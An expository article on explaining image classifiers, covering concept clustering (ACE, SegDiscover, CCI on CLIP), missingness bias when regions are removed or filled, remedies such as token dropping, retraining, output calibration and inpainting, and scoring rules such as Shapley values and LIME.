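A cluster found in one image may be peculiar to that image. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), by Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, introduced ACE, a method that groups similar segments from many images into what it calls concepts. ACE takes about 50 images of a class and uses SLIC to segment each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges every segment to the classifier's input size and runs it through the classifier. K-means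 then groups segments with similar activations in a late layer, and ACE discards those far from the centre of their group. SLIC draws the segment boundaries from colour and position, so the model's features affect only how the segments are grouped.

ACE ranks the concepts with an earlier measure called TCAV. This is the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards those of the concept. For basketball images, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

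Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the rankings by changing images. On 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, removing the five highest-ranked concepts made the classifier, Inception-V3, wrong on more than 80% of the images it had labelled correctly. Keeping only those five concepts restored about 80% of its original accuracy. They then placed examples of a class's top four concepts at random on a blank canvas. For 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier labelled more than 80% of these pictures correctly. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. For those 20 classes, the concepts are largely sufficient without their normal arrangement.

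*SegDiscover* (Huang, Chen and Rudin, 2022) extends the grouping to whole scenes without using class labels. It cuts images into superpixels, merges very small or irregular ones with neighbours of similar hue, and runs each through an encoder trained without labels. It uses k-means to make more clusters than needed, then groups the cluster centres with spectral clustering, a relative of the normalised cut. K-means alone does badly because some concepts vary much more than others. Finally, SegDiscover trains a segmentation network to predict the cluster labels from whole images, where the wider context can correct errors such as a piece of wall placed in the "sky" cluster.

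Huang and colleagues suggest replacing the encoder with any model one wants to understand and using the clusters to see what it has learned. However, the final training step also changes the encoder's weights, so the refined segments come from a different network than the one under study. The clusters from before that step are better evidence about the original model.

### What clusters reveal about ten vision transformers

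In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) avoid any such training because it would distort the features they want to examine. They compare eight vision transformers trained without labels, including DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE, with CLIP and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Most of their results are for COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also labels backgrounds such as sky and grass, with the labels grouped into 27 classes.

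Yu and colleagues extracted four kinds of vector for each patch at every layer: its token, and the query, key and value that the attention layer computes from it. Attention compares queries with keys to determine how much each patch contributes to another, then mixes the values in those proportions. They used k-means to sort the patches of all images together into 27 clusters, matched these clusters to the 27 human classes as well as possible, and measured their overlap.

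They also measured how strongly the clusters depend on position. If P is a pixel's position and C its cluster, the measure is

I(P; C)/H(C).

H(C) is the uncertainty about a pixel's cluster, and I(P; C) is how much knowing the pixel's position reduces that uncertainty. The measure would be 1 if the left half of every image belonged to one cluster and the right half to another, and 0 if each cluster were as common at one position as at any other. Human labels also score above 0, since sky is usually at the top, so Yu and colleagues use the human labels' score as a baseline.

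How a model was trained strongly affected how much its keys depended on position. MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and its keys for the bottom left corner of every image fell in the same cluster. Keys from the other models whose training included this task, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, also depended strongly on position. DINO's keys depended on it much less and followed image content more closely. Across models, layers and types of vector, stronger dependence on position went with worse agreement with human labels (correlation −0.59).

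Larger models did not always give better segments. DINOv3-Large's tokens from the top and bottom of images formed clusters that best matched "ceiling" and "floor", whatever the images showed. The smaller DINOv3-Base had this problem only at the bottom, and less strongly. Yu and colleagues suspect this is why the larger model's segments match human labels less well, but say other differences between the models could contribute. In iBOT, another model trained without labels, the larger version grouped the heads of people and different animals together more consistently. A model with such finer clusters can score worse against labels for whole objects without having learned less.

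The choice of vector therefore matters as well as the choice of model. Tokens matched human labels best in every model except MAE-Large. TokenCut and CutLER use DINO's keys, which earlier work found to be better than its tokens. Yu and colleagues explain that those methods look for object boundaries within one image, so the finding may not apply to categories across images. With DINOv3-Large tokens, a dog's paws and the snow around them could share a segment just because both are near the bottom of the picture.

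Even a simple rescaling can change the segments. The last step in these transformers, layer normalisation, shifts and rescales each token's entries. Segmenting the same images with DINOv3's final tokens from after this step instead of before it raised the overlap with human labels by more than 15 percentage points, in both the base and the large model.

### Represented and used

Features that segment an image well show what a model represents, but not what its output depends on. Suppose a classifier represents each patch by two numbers, (a, b). Dog patches are (1, 0), snow patches (0, 1) and grass patches (0, −1), and the score for "husky" is the average of a over all patches. K-means with three clusters separates dog, snow and grass perfectly. But replacing all the snow with grass changes only b, so the score stays the same even though the classifier represents the two backgrounds differently.

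Conversely, k-means can fail to separate a feature that the score relies on heavily. Suppose we add a third number c, which is 0.05 for dog patches that show a collar and 0 for all others, and the score is the average of a + 40c. A patch with a collar now contributes 3 to the sum, whereas an ordinary dog patch contributes 1. But k-means groups patches by distance, and 0.05 is tiny compared with the distance between dog and snow, which is about 1.4, so it puts the collar in the dog cluster.

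Clustering weights each direction in the features by its size, but the later layers may amplify some directions and ignore others. Finding out which ones affect the output requires changing something and measuring the output again. Yu and colleagues did not do this; they compared clusters with labels and positions. Their eight models trained without labels also have no class scores to test. If someone built a classifier from such a model, what it relied on would depend partly on the layers added and trained for the task.

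### Blocking one cluster at a time in CLIP

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, combine clustering with a test of the output. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), measures how much each cluster of patches contributes to the similarity that CLIP assigns to an image and a phrase. CLIP's image encoder processes the patch tokens together with one extra token, the summary token, whose final vector represents the whole image. CCI proceeds as follows:

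1. Sort the patch tokens into K clusters with k-means. Agarwal and colleagues use K = 7. The common version of CLIP that they mainly study has 14 by 14 patches, so a cluster contains 28 on average.
2. Compute the normal similarity s, which is the cosine of the angle between the summary token's final vector and the phrase's vector.
3. Choose a cluster k and block attention to it. The encoder turns raw attention scores into weights with softmax, so setting a patch's score to minus infinity gives it a weight of zero. The weights of the other patches grow to fill the gap.
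4. Compute the new similarity s_k and the drop Δs_k = s − s_k.
5. Repeat this for every cluster, and divide each drop by the sum of all drops to get the cluster's weight in the final heatmap.

Suppose the similarity between a photograph and "a photo of a husky" is 0.30. It falls to 0.22 with the dog cluster blocked and to 0.28 with the snow blocked, and stays at 0.30 with the sky blocked. The drops are 0.08, 0.02 and 0, so the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Drops of 0.008, 0.002 and 0 would give the same weights, so the heatmap shows each cluster's share of the effect but not how large the effect is. A tester should therefore report the drops as well.

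K-means doesn't use position directly, so two huskies in a photograph will often fall into the same cluster unless they look different enough to form separate ones. When they share a cluster, CCI blocks both at once.

The accounts of CCI differ on where step 3 happens. In the 2025 text, the encoder blocks attention to the cluster in every layer. The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Concept Regions Matter* limits this to the encoder's last block, meaning the last attention layer and the processing that follows it. According to the supplement, this is why CCI needs no separate full run for each cluster. Blocking attention in every layer would require seven extra full runs for seven clusters, so the supplement is more likely to describe the method as published. It doesn't establish which procedure produced the figures in the 2025 text.

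The difference affects what a drop in similarity means. Patches influence each other and the summary token only through attention, so blocking attention to a cluster in every layer gives the same result as dropping its tokens at the start, and no information from those patches can reach the output.

Blocking a cluster only in the last block removes much less, because earlier layers have already mixed information between patches and passed some of it to the summary token. If a dog patch has absorbed information about the surrounding snow, that information still reaches the output when CCI blocks the snow cluster. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that the snow didn't matter.

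A large drop in similarity can also mislead. Yu and colleagues note that some vision transformers use background patches to store information about the whole image, so blocking such a patch may lower the similarity even if the background pixels are irrelevant. When CCI blocks a group of tokens in the last transformer block, it measures how much the output relies on those tokens at that stage. Testing whether the output relies on the part of the image under those tokens requires changing the image itself.

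Agarwal and colleagues make such a change in their deletion test on ImageNet. They rank the pixels by CCI's heatmap and replace the highest-ranked 0.5%, about as many as one patch contains, with random noise. They repeat this 100 times, until about half the image is noise, and record CLIP's accuracy at each step. The area under the deletion curve, where smaller is better, is 0.181 for CCI and 0.246 for the next best method, Grad-ECLIP, which uses gradients. In the insertion test, where larger is better, the area is 0.418 for CCI and 0.384 for Grad-ECLIP.

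CCI also did better at retrieving COCO images from captions. When the correct image had to be among the top five results, CCI's deletion area was 0.106, against 0.267 for Grad-ECLIP. In the 2026 supplement, the deletion results on ImageNet change little for values of K from 3 to 10. The supplement also describes a study in which 41 people judged which heatmap best highlighted the features of the class, and they chose CCI's in 91.2% of comparisons. Their judgments depend on what people consider typical of the class, which may not match what CLIP relies on.

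Agarwal and colleagues use CCI to sort CLIP's errors by whether the object or the background caused them, so any weakness in the heatmaps carries over to those counts. The deletion test supports the heatmaps, but the random noise may add missingness bias. Because the test uses the same kind of noise for every method, the difference between 0.181 and 0.246 is more informative than either number alone. However, the pattern of the noise varies by method. CCI gives all patches in a cluster the same weight, so the noise tends to cover whole objects, while a more scattered heatmap spreads it over many small spots. CLIP may react differently to these two patterns, even when the same amount of useful content is missing.

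## Removing a region from an image

A pixel can't be empty, so removing a region means replacing it with something else. The deletion test for CCI used random noise. The difference f(x) − f(x′) therefore includes the effect of the new content as well as the loss of the old, which causes missingness bias.

### What each filling leaves behind

The usual ways to fill a removed region are with black, the average colour of the training images, a blurred copy of the region, or random noise. The average colour, which is a medium grey for ImageNet, seems neutral because many networks subtract it from every image first. A pixel of that grey therefore enters the network as zero and adds nothing to a filter's sum.

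Covering a region with a grey patch can add strong edges that were not in the photograph. For example, if a grey patch (0) is surrounded by snow (0.9), a filter that subtracts each pixel's value from that of its right-hand neighbour gives 0 throughout the snow and throughout the patch, but −0.9 at the patch's left border and 0.9 at its right border.

If the patch has the shape of an object, its edges show the object's outline. In *SegNBDT*, Wan, Ho and colleagues (2020) list three things a network can use to recognise an object covered in black: its shape, the jump in brightness at the border, and the mismatch between the patch and its surroundings in properties such as average brightness. They shuffle the region's pixels instead, which keeps its colours and softens the jump in brightness but destroys the arrangement of the pixels. Shuffling would work poorly for snow, because the region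 would still be white.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much of an object remains after its region is filled in different ways. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs of birds, outlined each bird with a segmentation model, and filled the outlined region in four ways. One was inpainting, in which a generative model drew background where the bird had been. They then ran the edited images through Inception-v3, a convolutional network.

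| Filling of the bird's outline | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original image) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blurring removes the least information, because the bird's colours and rough shape remain. In another test, Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire images, and the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32. A small change in the model's output after blurring a region is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on that region.

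Noise gives the lowest accuracy, but this may be partly because it pushes the classifier towards an unrelated class, so it isn't necessarily the cleanest way to remove a bird. Even an ideal filling could leave accuracy above chance. If the water around a missing duck is enough for the classifier to choose the label "drake", a correct answer shows that it relies on the water, not that the removal failed.

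### How black squares change the answers

Jain and colleagues studied the effect of the filling itself. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet images into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. For ResNet-50, they removed squares by making them black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they left out the corresponding patch tokens. They removed the squares at random, most salient first, or least salient first, as ranked by a saliency map from a ResNet-50.

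One of their examples is a photograph of a flatworm. Whichever squares they blacked out, ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". A photograph with scattered black squares looks something like a crossword. With the same squares missing, ViT-S labelled it "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug".

Across the whole set of original images, ResNet-50 predicted all 1,000 labels about equally often. When half of each image was blacked out at random, its predictions shifted heavily towards a few labels, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while those of ViT-S remained spread over the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient squares were blacked out first, so the loss of important content can't be the main reason for these changes.

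A changed label may still be sensible, such as "sea slug" for a picture of a flatworm. Jain and colleagues measured how close in meaning each new label was to the original using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of concepts. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels had little connection to the picture, while ViT-S's were still related to the original label.

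Other flat colours and coloured noise distorted the predictions about as much as black did. Blur distorted them less, but it leaves some of the content in place. The bias also appeared in other convolutional networks and when SLIC superpixels replaced the squares, but it was weaker for very large squares. Agarwal and Nguyen found a similar bias with grey superpixels. Among 100,000 partly greyed-out pictures made from 200 photographs, about 20.5% received one of just three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom).

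Missingness bias can easily be mistaken for reliance. Jain and colleagues trained both kinds of model to list the objects in COCO photographs, then blacked out the people in 21,634 of them. ResNet-50 changed its list of the other objects more than ViT-S did. ResNet-50 may use people to recognise the things around them, but the black areas alone could also have changed its list.

### Judging removal by removal

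Many explanation methods remove regions of an image and observe the model's output. One of these methods is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used on the wolves and huskies. It hides random regions in many copies of an image and scores each region from the resulting outputs. If the filling distorts those outputs, it should also distort the scores.

Jain and colleagues tested this by computing LIME explanations with eight filling colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they took the k highest-scoring squares from each explanation and divided the number of squares in both sets by the number in at least one. Two random sets of 20 squares out of 196, for example, share about two, which gives 2/38, or 0.05. For ResNet-50, the explanations from different colours agreed little more than random ones, so the choice of colour, which has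 nothing to do with the photograph, largely determined which regions looked important.

A common way to check an explanation is the top-k test, in which one removes the k highest-scoring regions and sees whether the answer changes. The faster the answers change as k grows, the better the explanation is supposed to be. Jain and colleagues ran this test on each model with four explanations:

- the model's own LIME explanation
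- one from a second model of the same design, trained from a different random start
- one from the other design (ViT-S for ResNet-50, and the reverse)
- a random ranking of the squares

On ResNet-50, all four changed the answers at about the same rate. On ViT-S, when tokens were left out, the model's own explanation changed the answers fastest, followed by its twin's. The random ranking and the explanation from ResNet-50 had little effect. Masks found with Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game and filled with black also did no better than random on ResNet-50.

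The top-k test therefore can't validate a removal-based explanation when blacking out almost any region changes the model's answer. LIME may give a square a high score because blacking it out disrupts the network, and the test then blacks out the same square and counts the disruption as a success. ResNet-50's answers changed quickly, which would have seemed to support the explanations if there had been no random ranking for comparison.

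The test sometimes works better than this. Agarwal and Nguyen computed deletion curves for another ResNet-50 by setting pixels to zero, and the average area under the curve was 0.208 for random heatmaps and 0.136 for LIME (smaller is better). They measured the probability of the class, which can register differences that a count of changed answers misses. Their LIME explanations also used about 50 superpixels per image, which are larger than Jain and colleagues' squares. But on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, heatmaps from a sliding grey square had an area of 0.256, worse than the 0.215 for random ones. A deletion score therefore needs to be compared with the score for a random ranking of regions of the same size and shape.

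### Leaving out patch tokens

One remedy is to delete the region's patch tokens, so the network receives no colour or edge in place of the region. The researcher deletes them only after adding each square's position to its token, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out squares, to see whether the improvement came from the transformer or from leaving out the tokens. Both contributed, since ViT-S with black squares showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and leaving out the tokens reduced the bias further.

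Most transformers are trained only on complete sets of tokens, so an incomplete set is also unusual for them. To check whether this matters, Jain and colleagues trained a new ViT-S with half of the tokens missing from each image. It behaved almost the same as the original as they removed squares, which suggests that the original could already handle missing tokens. They showed this for fairly small transformers trained on ImageNet, and other models may handle missing tokens less well.

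Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use the technique to look for shortcuts. They leave out one token at a time and record its influence

Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ,

where ŷ is the probability of the correct class with all 196 tokens and ŷ₋ₖ is the probability without token k. They then divide the largest influence outside the human-drawn box around the object by the largest influence inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential square lies outside the box.

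Kang and colleagues applied this to three transformers of the same design, one trained only on labels and two first trained without labels, one with DINO and one with MAE. On 26,317 ImageNet images that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for the label-only model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. In some images the most influential token lay on a watermark. For the class "ping-pong ball", the average was above 3 in all three models. Some square elsewhere mattered more than the ball, even though the ball often fits inside a single square and leaving out one token can remove it entirely.

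The ratio is harder to interpret for large objects. If a dog covers 100 squares, removing any one of them may have little effect because most of the dog is still visible, just as one dog is still visible after the other is removed from a photograph of two huskies. If a watermark fits into one square, removing that square erases it completely. The ratio can then exceed 1 even if removing the whole dog would change the output far more than removing the watermark. Some boxes are also wrong. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the box covers only a few of the plants, so the rest of the field counts as background.

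Leaving out tokens has other drawbacks. It requires a transformer and access to its internal steps. It can remove only whole square patches, so when Jain and colleagues removed superpixels from a transformer's input, they dropped every token that a superpixel touched, which also removed a strip of its surroundings. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so the gaps still have the shape of the missing object, and a transformer could in principle use that shape.

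### Retraining on masked images

Another remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018. It trains new copies of the model on images with pixels already blacked out, then uses these copies to test explanations. Images with black areas are then no longer out of distribution, so a fall in accuracy is more likely to reflect the lost content.

When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out, its predictions changed much less readily as squares were removed. The top-k test also began to work, in that removing the squares ranked highest by the retrained network's own LIME explanation now changed its predictions faster than removing those ranked highest by the other three.

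Retraining takes a lot of computing time. A single ResNet-50 took Jain and colleagues about 20 hours on four graphics processors, and ROAR needs several copies. A more serious problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, is that the retrained copy is a different model. Suppose the original classifier separates wolves from huskies by the snow at the bottom of the picture. When half of the squares are black during training, the snow is often hidden, which pushes the copy to use the animal's face as well. Removing the snow may then hardly affect the copy, although the original depends on it. Retraining can help compare explanation methods, but it can't establish what one particular model relies on.

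### Correcting the outputs afterwards

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network as it is and correct only its outputs. They measure missingness bias by how far removal shifts the overall mix of predicted classes:

bias(f) = D_KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ_c p′_c log(p′_c / p_c).

Here p_c is the share of complete images that the model assigns to class c, and p′_c is the share after random patches have been removed. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a classifier labels half of the complete brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 90% of them "healthy" once patches are missing. With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) = 0.37.

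This measure misses errors that cancel out. If removal made the classifier swap the labels of 100 tumour scans and 100 healthy ones, the mix of predicted labels would stay the same and the bias would be 0, despite 200 wrong answers. The measure can also be too high, because random removal sometimes covers the tumour, and then "healthy" is a reasonable answer. However, Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided removing the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, so covered tumours don't explain all of it.

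Their correction, MCal, takes the raw class scores z and replaces them with

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a square matrix with one row per class and b is a list of constants. With four classes, this means only 20 numbers to learn. The training data are pairs of images, one complete and one with patches missing. MCal adjusts W and b so that the corrected answer for the incomplete image matches the network's own answer for the complete one. This is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, and it took at most five seconds in their experiments. Because the bias grows with the amount removed, they recommend a separate correction for each amount.

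Suppose that black patches lower the tumour score. A scan with a visible tumour gets the scores (1, 2) for "tumour" and "healthy", and a healthy scan gets (0, 3), so the network calls both healthy. Adding 1.5 to every tumour score gives (2.5, 2) and (1.5, 3), and both answers are now right. If the patches had covered the tumour and both scans had the scores (1, 2), no choice of W and b could tell them apart, because MCal only corrects the scores and can't restore evidence that the network never received.

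Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal with a vision transformer on brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue images. They blacked out patches instead of leaving out their tokens, and the transformer showed clear missingness bias. In one example, it diagnosed the complete scan correctly but classified it as healthy when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Using a transformer therefore doesn't avoid the bias if the researcher still paints over the patches.

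On one of the three image sets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.0088. Using the average colour in place of black reduced it only to 0.097, and making the transformer ignore the missing patches reduced it only to 0.150. Retraining left a bias of between 0.0007 and 0.027, depending on the image set. Across the medical images, texts and tables that Sridhar and colleagues tried, MCal often did better than retraining when it used a separate correction for each amount removed. A single correction for all amounts usually did worse than retraining.

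The figure of 0.150 is surprising, since Jain and colleagues found that leaving out tokens nearly eliminated the shift on ImageNet. One possible reason is that signs of disease can be small, so removing half of the patches often removes the sign too. Even a model without missingness bias would then predict "healthy" more often, and the measure would count this as bias.

The same ambiguity affects MCal. It trains the model to give its original answer even when the evidence for that answer is missing, so it may also suppress some of the change that a test of reliance is meant to detect. On the brain scans, the regions that LIME ranked highest for the corrected model preserved more of its confidence when everything else was black. But MCal had trained the model to keep its answers on images with black patches, so some of this improvement would be expected even if the rankings were no better.

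MCal needs the model's raw scores, which many commercial services don't provide. It is also harder to fit with many classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W and b contain 1,001,000 numbers, which would overfit if there were too few training pairs. Sridhar and colleagues suggest using only the diagonal of W in such cases, which leaves 2,000 numbers to fit.

### Filling the hole with plausible content

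Instead of making the model tolerate strange images, a researcher can try to avoid producing them. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, ask what the classifier would answer on average if region R contained something else that suits the rest of the picture. If x_R is the content of the region and x_rest is everything outside it, this average is

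f(x_rest) = E[f(x̂_R, x_rest)], with x̂_R drawn from p(x_R | x_rest).

The term p(x_R | x_rest) is the probability of each possible content of the region, given its surroundings. Nobody knows this distribution exactly, so Chang and colleagues approximate it with an inpainting model. In principle, one draws several fillings, runs the classifier on each, and averages the outputs. If a ball is removed from a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the fillings might show grass, a stick or a shadow. If the classifier gives "husky" probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 for these, the average is 0.7. The effect of the ball is the original probability minus this average.

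Chang and colleagues then use a method called FIDO to search for a small region that is sufficient for the label. FIDO gives every pixel a probability of being kept. It repeatedly draws random masks from these probabilities, fills in the pixels that are not kept, and adjusts the probabilities so that the class score stays high while few pixels remain. This takes about a minute per image. Chang and colleagues compared six ways to fill in the removed pixels: average colour, blur, noise, the average of nearby pixels, and two learned inpainting models. When they removed random pixels from 1,000 images, a ResNet gave the correct class a higher probability with either inpainting model than with any of the other four fillings.

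Chang and colleagues had a problem scoring the resulting explanations, because they were testing methods of removal by removing pixels. In one test, they replaced pixels in order of importance and counted how many it took to lower the class score. They filled the pixels with CA, the stronger of the two inpainting models, which had also produced their best explanations. They acknowledge that this may favour their method. However, FIDO also needed fewer pixels with the other inpainting model or the average of nearby pixels, which lacked this advantage, than with flat colour, blur or noise.

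In another test, they crop the image to the smallest box that contains all the highlighted pixels, enlarge the crop, and run the classifier on it, without filling in any pixels. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the image (counted as at least 5%) minus the logarithm of the class probability, so a small box that still gives the right answer scores low. Over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, FIDO scored −0.021 with CA, 0.766 with blur and 0.836 with average colour, compared with 0.392 for the human-drawn boxes.

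CA was the worst of the six fillings at locating the object. Its boxes missed the human-drawn box in 57.0% of images, compared with 53.1% for average colour. Chang and colleagues didn't expect a close match, because FIDO looks for the few pixels that matter to the classifier, not the whole object. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, it highlighted part of the net around the fish. The classifier could well be using the net as a shortcut, if many of the tench in the training images are in nets.

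Agarwal and Nguyen added the same inpainting model to three existing methods: Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square, LIME, and a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game. A grey square often lowered the class probability while it was still some way from the object. Over 1,000 images, a grey square outside the object's bounding box changed the probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted square. Inpainting also made LIME more consistent. With 150 superpixels, the average similarity between heatmaps from different random samples rose from 0.16 to 0.37, where 1 would mean identical maps. Even at 0.37, two runs of LIME on the same photograph could highlight quite different regions.

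Inpainting also improved all three methods' deletion scores on ImageNet: from 0.200 to 0.177 for the sliding square, from 0.136 to 0.117 for LIME, and from 0.153 to 0.131 for the deletion game. Agarwal and Nguyen computed these scores by setting pixels to zero, so the inpainted versions didn't benefit from using the same fill as the test. But the improvements are modest, and zeroing pixels introduces missingness bias into the scores.

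### When the generator puts the object back

An inpainting model fills a hole with whatever usually goes with the surroundings, which is sometimes the thing the researcher removed. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". Covering part of the car with a grey square reduces this to 0.391. When the same area is inpainted, the probability falls less. The car is visible on both sides of the hole, so the inpainting model completes it.

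A simple calculation shows how this distorts a test of reliance. Let q be the probability that the generator restores the old content, and let x′ be the image with different content in the region. If a restored region gives the same output as the original, the average output is q f(x) + (1 − q) f(x′), so the measured effect is

f(x) − [q f(x) + (1 − q) f(x′)] = (1 − q)[f(x) − f(x′)].

If the generator paints the removed feature back in a fraction q of its fillings, the measured effect is only 1 − q times the true effect. Suppose a classifier gives "husky" a probability of 0.9 with snow and 0.1 without it. A researcher removes the snow and leaves the dog. If the generator has also learned that huskies usually stand in snow, it may paint snow in eight out of ten fillings. The average output is then 0.74, and the measured effect is 0.16 instead of 0.8.

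Shortcuts are especially prone to this error because a cue that nearly always appears with an object is also the most plausible thing to paint beside it. The stronger the association in the generator's training images, the closer q is to 1 and the less the test detects. A better generator doesn't necessarily help, although Chang and colleagues write that their method is limited by how well the generative model captures the true distribution, and expect it to improve as such models do. If nine in ten photographs of huskies contain snow, a perfect model of p(x_R | x_rest) would still put the snow back most of the time.

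The averaging formula therefore measures how much the output depends on the region's actual content compared with what the surroundings already suggest, which is slightly different from reliance as defined here. If a region is fully predictable from the rest of the image, the effect is zero even if the classifier uses only that region. A small average drop may just mean that the generator filled the region with snow again, so to test reliance on snow, the researcher has to look at the fillings and compare the original with those that contain no snow. A large drop with a realistic, snow-free filling is good evidence of reliance.

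The size of the mask also matters. When it covered the whole freight car, the inpainting model drew the scene without the car and the probability fell substantially. Removing an entire object, with a small margin, is therefore safer than removing part of it. Even then, a generator may still infer what was there from other clues, such as a shadow or a reflection.

Tests of sufficiency keep the object and replace everything else, so the inpainting model has to generate a whole background. Agarwal and Nguyen tried this on 50 photographs of birds, but their model had not learned to do it and copied feathers and beaks into the surroundings. A classifier that still labels such a picture "bird" may be relying on the copies, which would make the kept region look more sufficient than it is.

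The two groups drew opposite conclusions about which search to use with inpainting. Chang and colleagues prefer to search for a small region that is enough to keep the score high. They found that searching for a region whose removal lowers the score highlighted more irrelevant spots, probably because there are many ways to raise the score of one of the other 999 classes, which lowers the score of the original class. Agarwal and Nguyen prefer to search for a region to remove, because inpainting models are trained to fill holes with background. On ImageNet, their version of this search had a better deletion score than FIDO (0.131 against 0.164) and failed to locate the object in 24.0% of images, against 27.9% for FIDO. But they also changed how the search grows its mask and when it stops, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from removing the object instead of the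 background.

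## Scoring regions from many removals

After choosing the regions and what to fill them with, a researcher can mask an image in many ways, and needs a rule for drawing a conclusion about each region from the model's outputs. The simplest rule is to remove each region once. Other rules are to average over many combinations of regions, or to search for a combination that changes the model's answer. Different rules can lead to different conclusions about which regions matter, even for the same image and model.

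### One region at a time

Suppose a classifier's score for "husky" depends as follows on what is visible in a photograph:

| Visible | Score for "husky" |
|---|---|
| Dog and snow | 0.9 |
| Dog only | 0.8 |
| Snow only | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Removing the dog lowers the classifier's score by 0.2 and removing the snow lowers it by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 0.8. Each cue can largely replace the other, so a test that removes one at a time makes both look unimportant. Removing only the snow has little effect, even though the classifier gives a score of 0.7 to snow without any dog.

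Cues that only work together cause the opposite error. If the score were 0.9 with both cues present and 0.1 otherwise, removing either one would lower it by 0.8, and the two drops would add up to twice the effect of removing both.

Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square and Kang and colleagues' token removals both follow this rule. It takes little compute, since it needs only one run of the model per region and one for the original image.

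### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team game among its players in 1953. For images, the regions are the players and the model's output is the winnings. One starts with an empty image, adds the regions one by one, and notes how much the output rises when region i arrives. The Shapley value of region i is the average of this rise over all possible orders:

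φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_π [f(P ∪ {i}) − f(P)].

Here n is the number of regions, π is an ordering of the regions, P is the set of regions that come before region i in that ordering, and f(P) is the model's output when only the regions in P are visible.

A dog and snow can be added in two orders. The dog raises the score by 0.7 if it comes first (from 0.1 to 0.8) and by 0.2 if it comes after the snow (from 0.7 to 0.9), so its average value is 0.45. The snow adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its average value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.8, which is the effect of removing both. The snow no longer looks negligible.

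Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, list four requirements, and only the Shapley value meets all of them. The regions' values add up to the total effect. Regions with the same effect in every combination get the same value, and a region that never has an effect gets zero. If the output is the sum of two functions, each region's value is the sum of its values for those functions.

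The effect of removing a region alone is only part of its Shapley value. With n regions, each one comes last in 1/n of the orders, and what it adds then equals the drop from removing it alone. That drop has a weight of 1/2 in the average when there are two regions. For the 196 tokens of a vision transformer, as Kang and colleagues point out, its weight is only 1/196, and the rest of the average depends on combinations that single removals don't cover.

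Averaging also loses information. A second classifier might score 0.9 with dog and snow, 0.55 with the dog only, 0.45 with the snow only, and 0.1 with neither. Its Shapley values are also 0.45 and 0.35. But if a score above 0.5 produces the label "husky", removing the dog changes the second classifier's label but not the first's. A researcher has to look at the scores for the separate combinations to tell substitutes from cues that add up.

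The main obstacle is that exact values require the output for every combination of regions, which means 1,024 images for 10 regions and far too many for 50. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (2017) therefore estimates these values from a sample of combinations. Approximations can lose some of the guarantees. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSHAP, a fast version for neural networks, on a network whose relevant pixels they knew. It found the right pixels but often confused those that counted for the answer with those that counted against it.

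### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for many partly masked copies of an image. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, set out the steps:

1. Divide the image into d segments, usually superpixels.
2. Draw N random lists z of d zeros and ones. For each list, make a copy of the image that keeps the segments marked 1 and fills those marked 0 with a fixed colour.
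3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability p of the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D/σ²), where D is the distance between z and a list of ones, which stands for the complete image. The setting σ controls how fast the weight falls as more segments go missing.
5. Find the linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d that minimises Σ π(z)(g(z) − p)² + Ω(g). The term Ω(g) is an optional penalty for using many segments.

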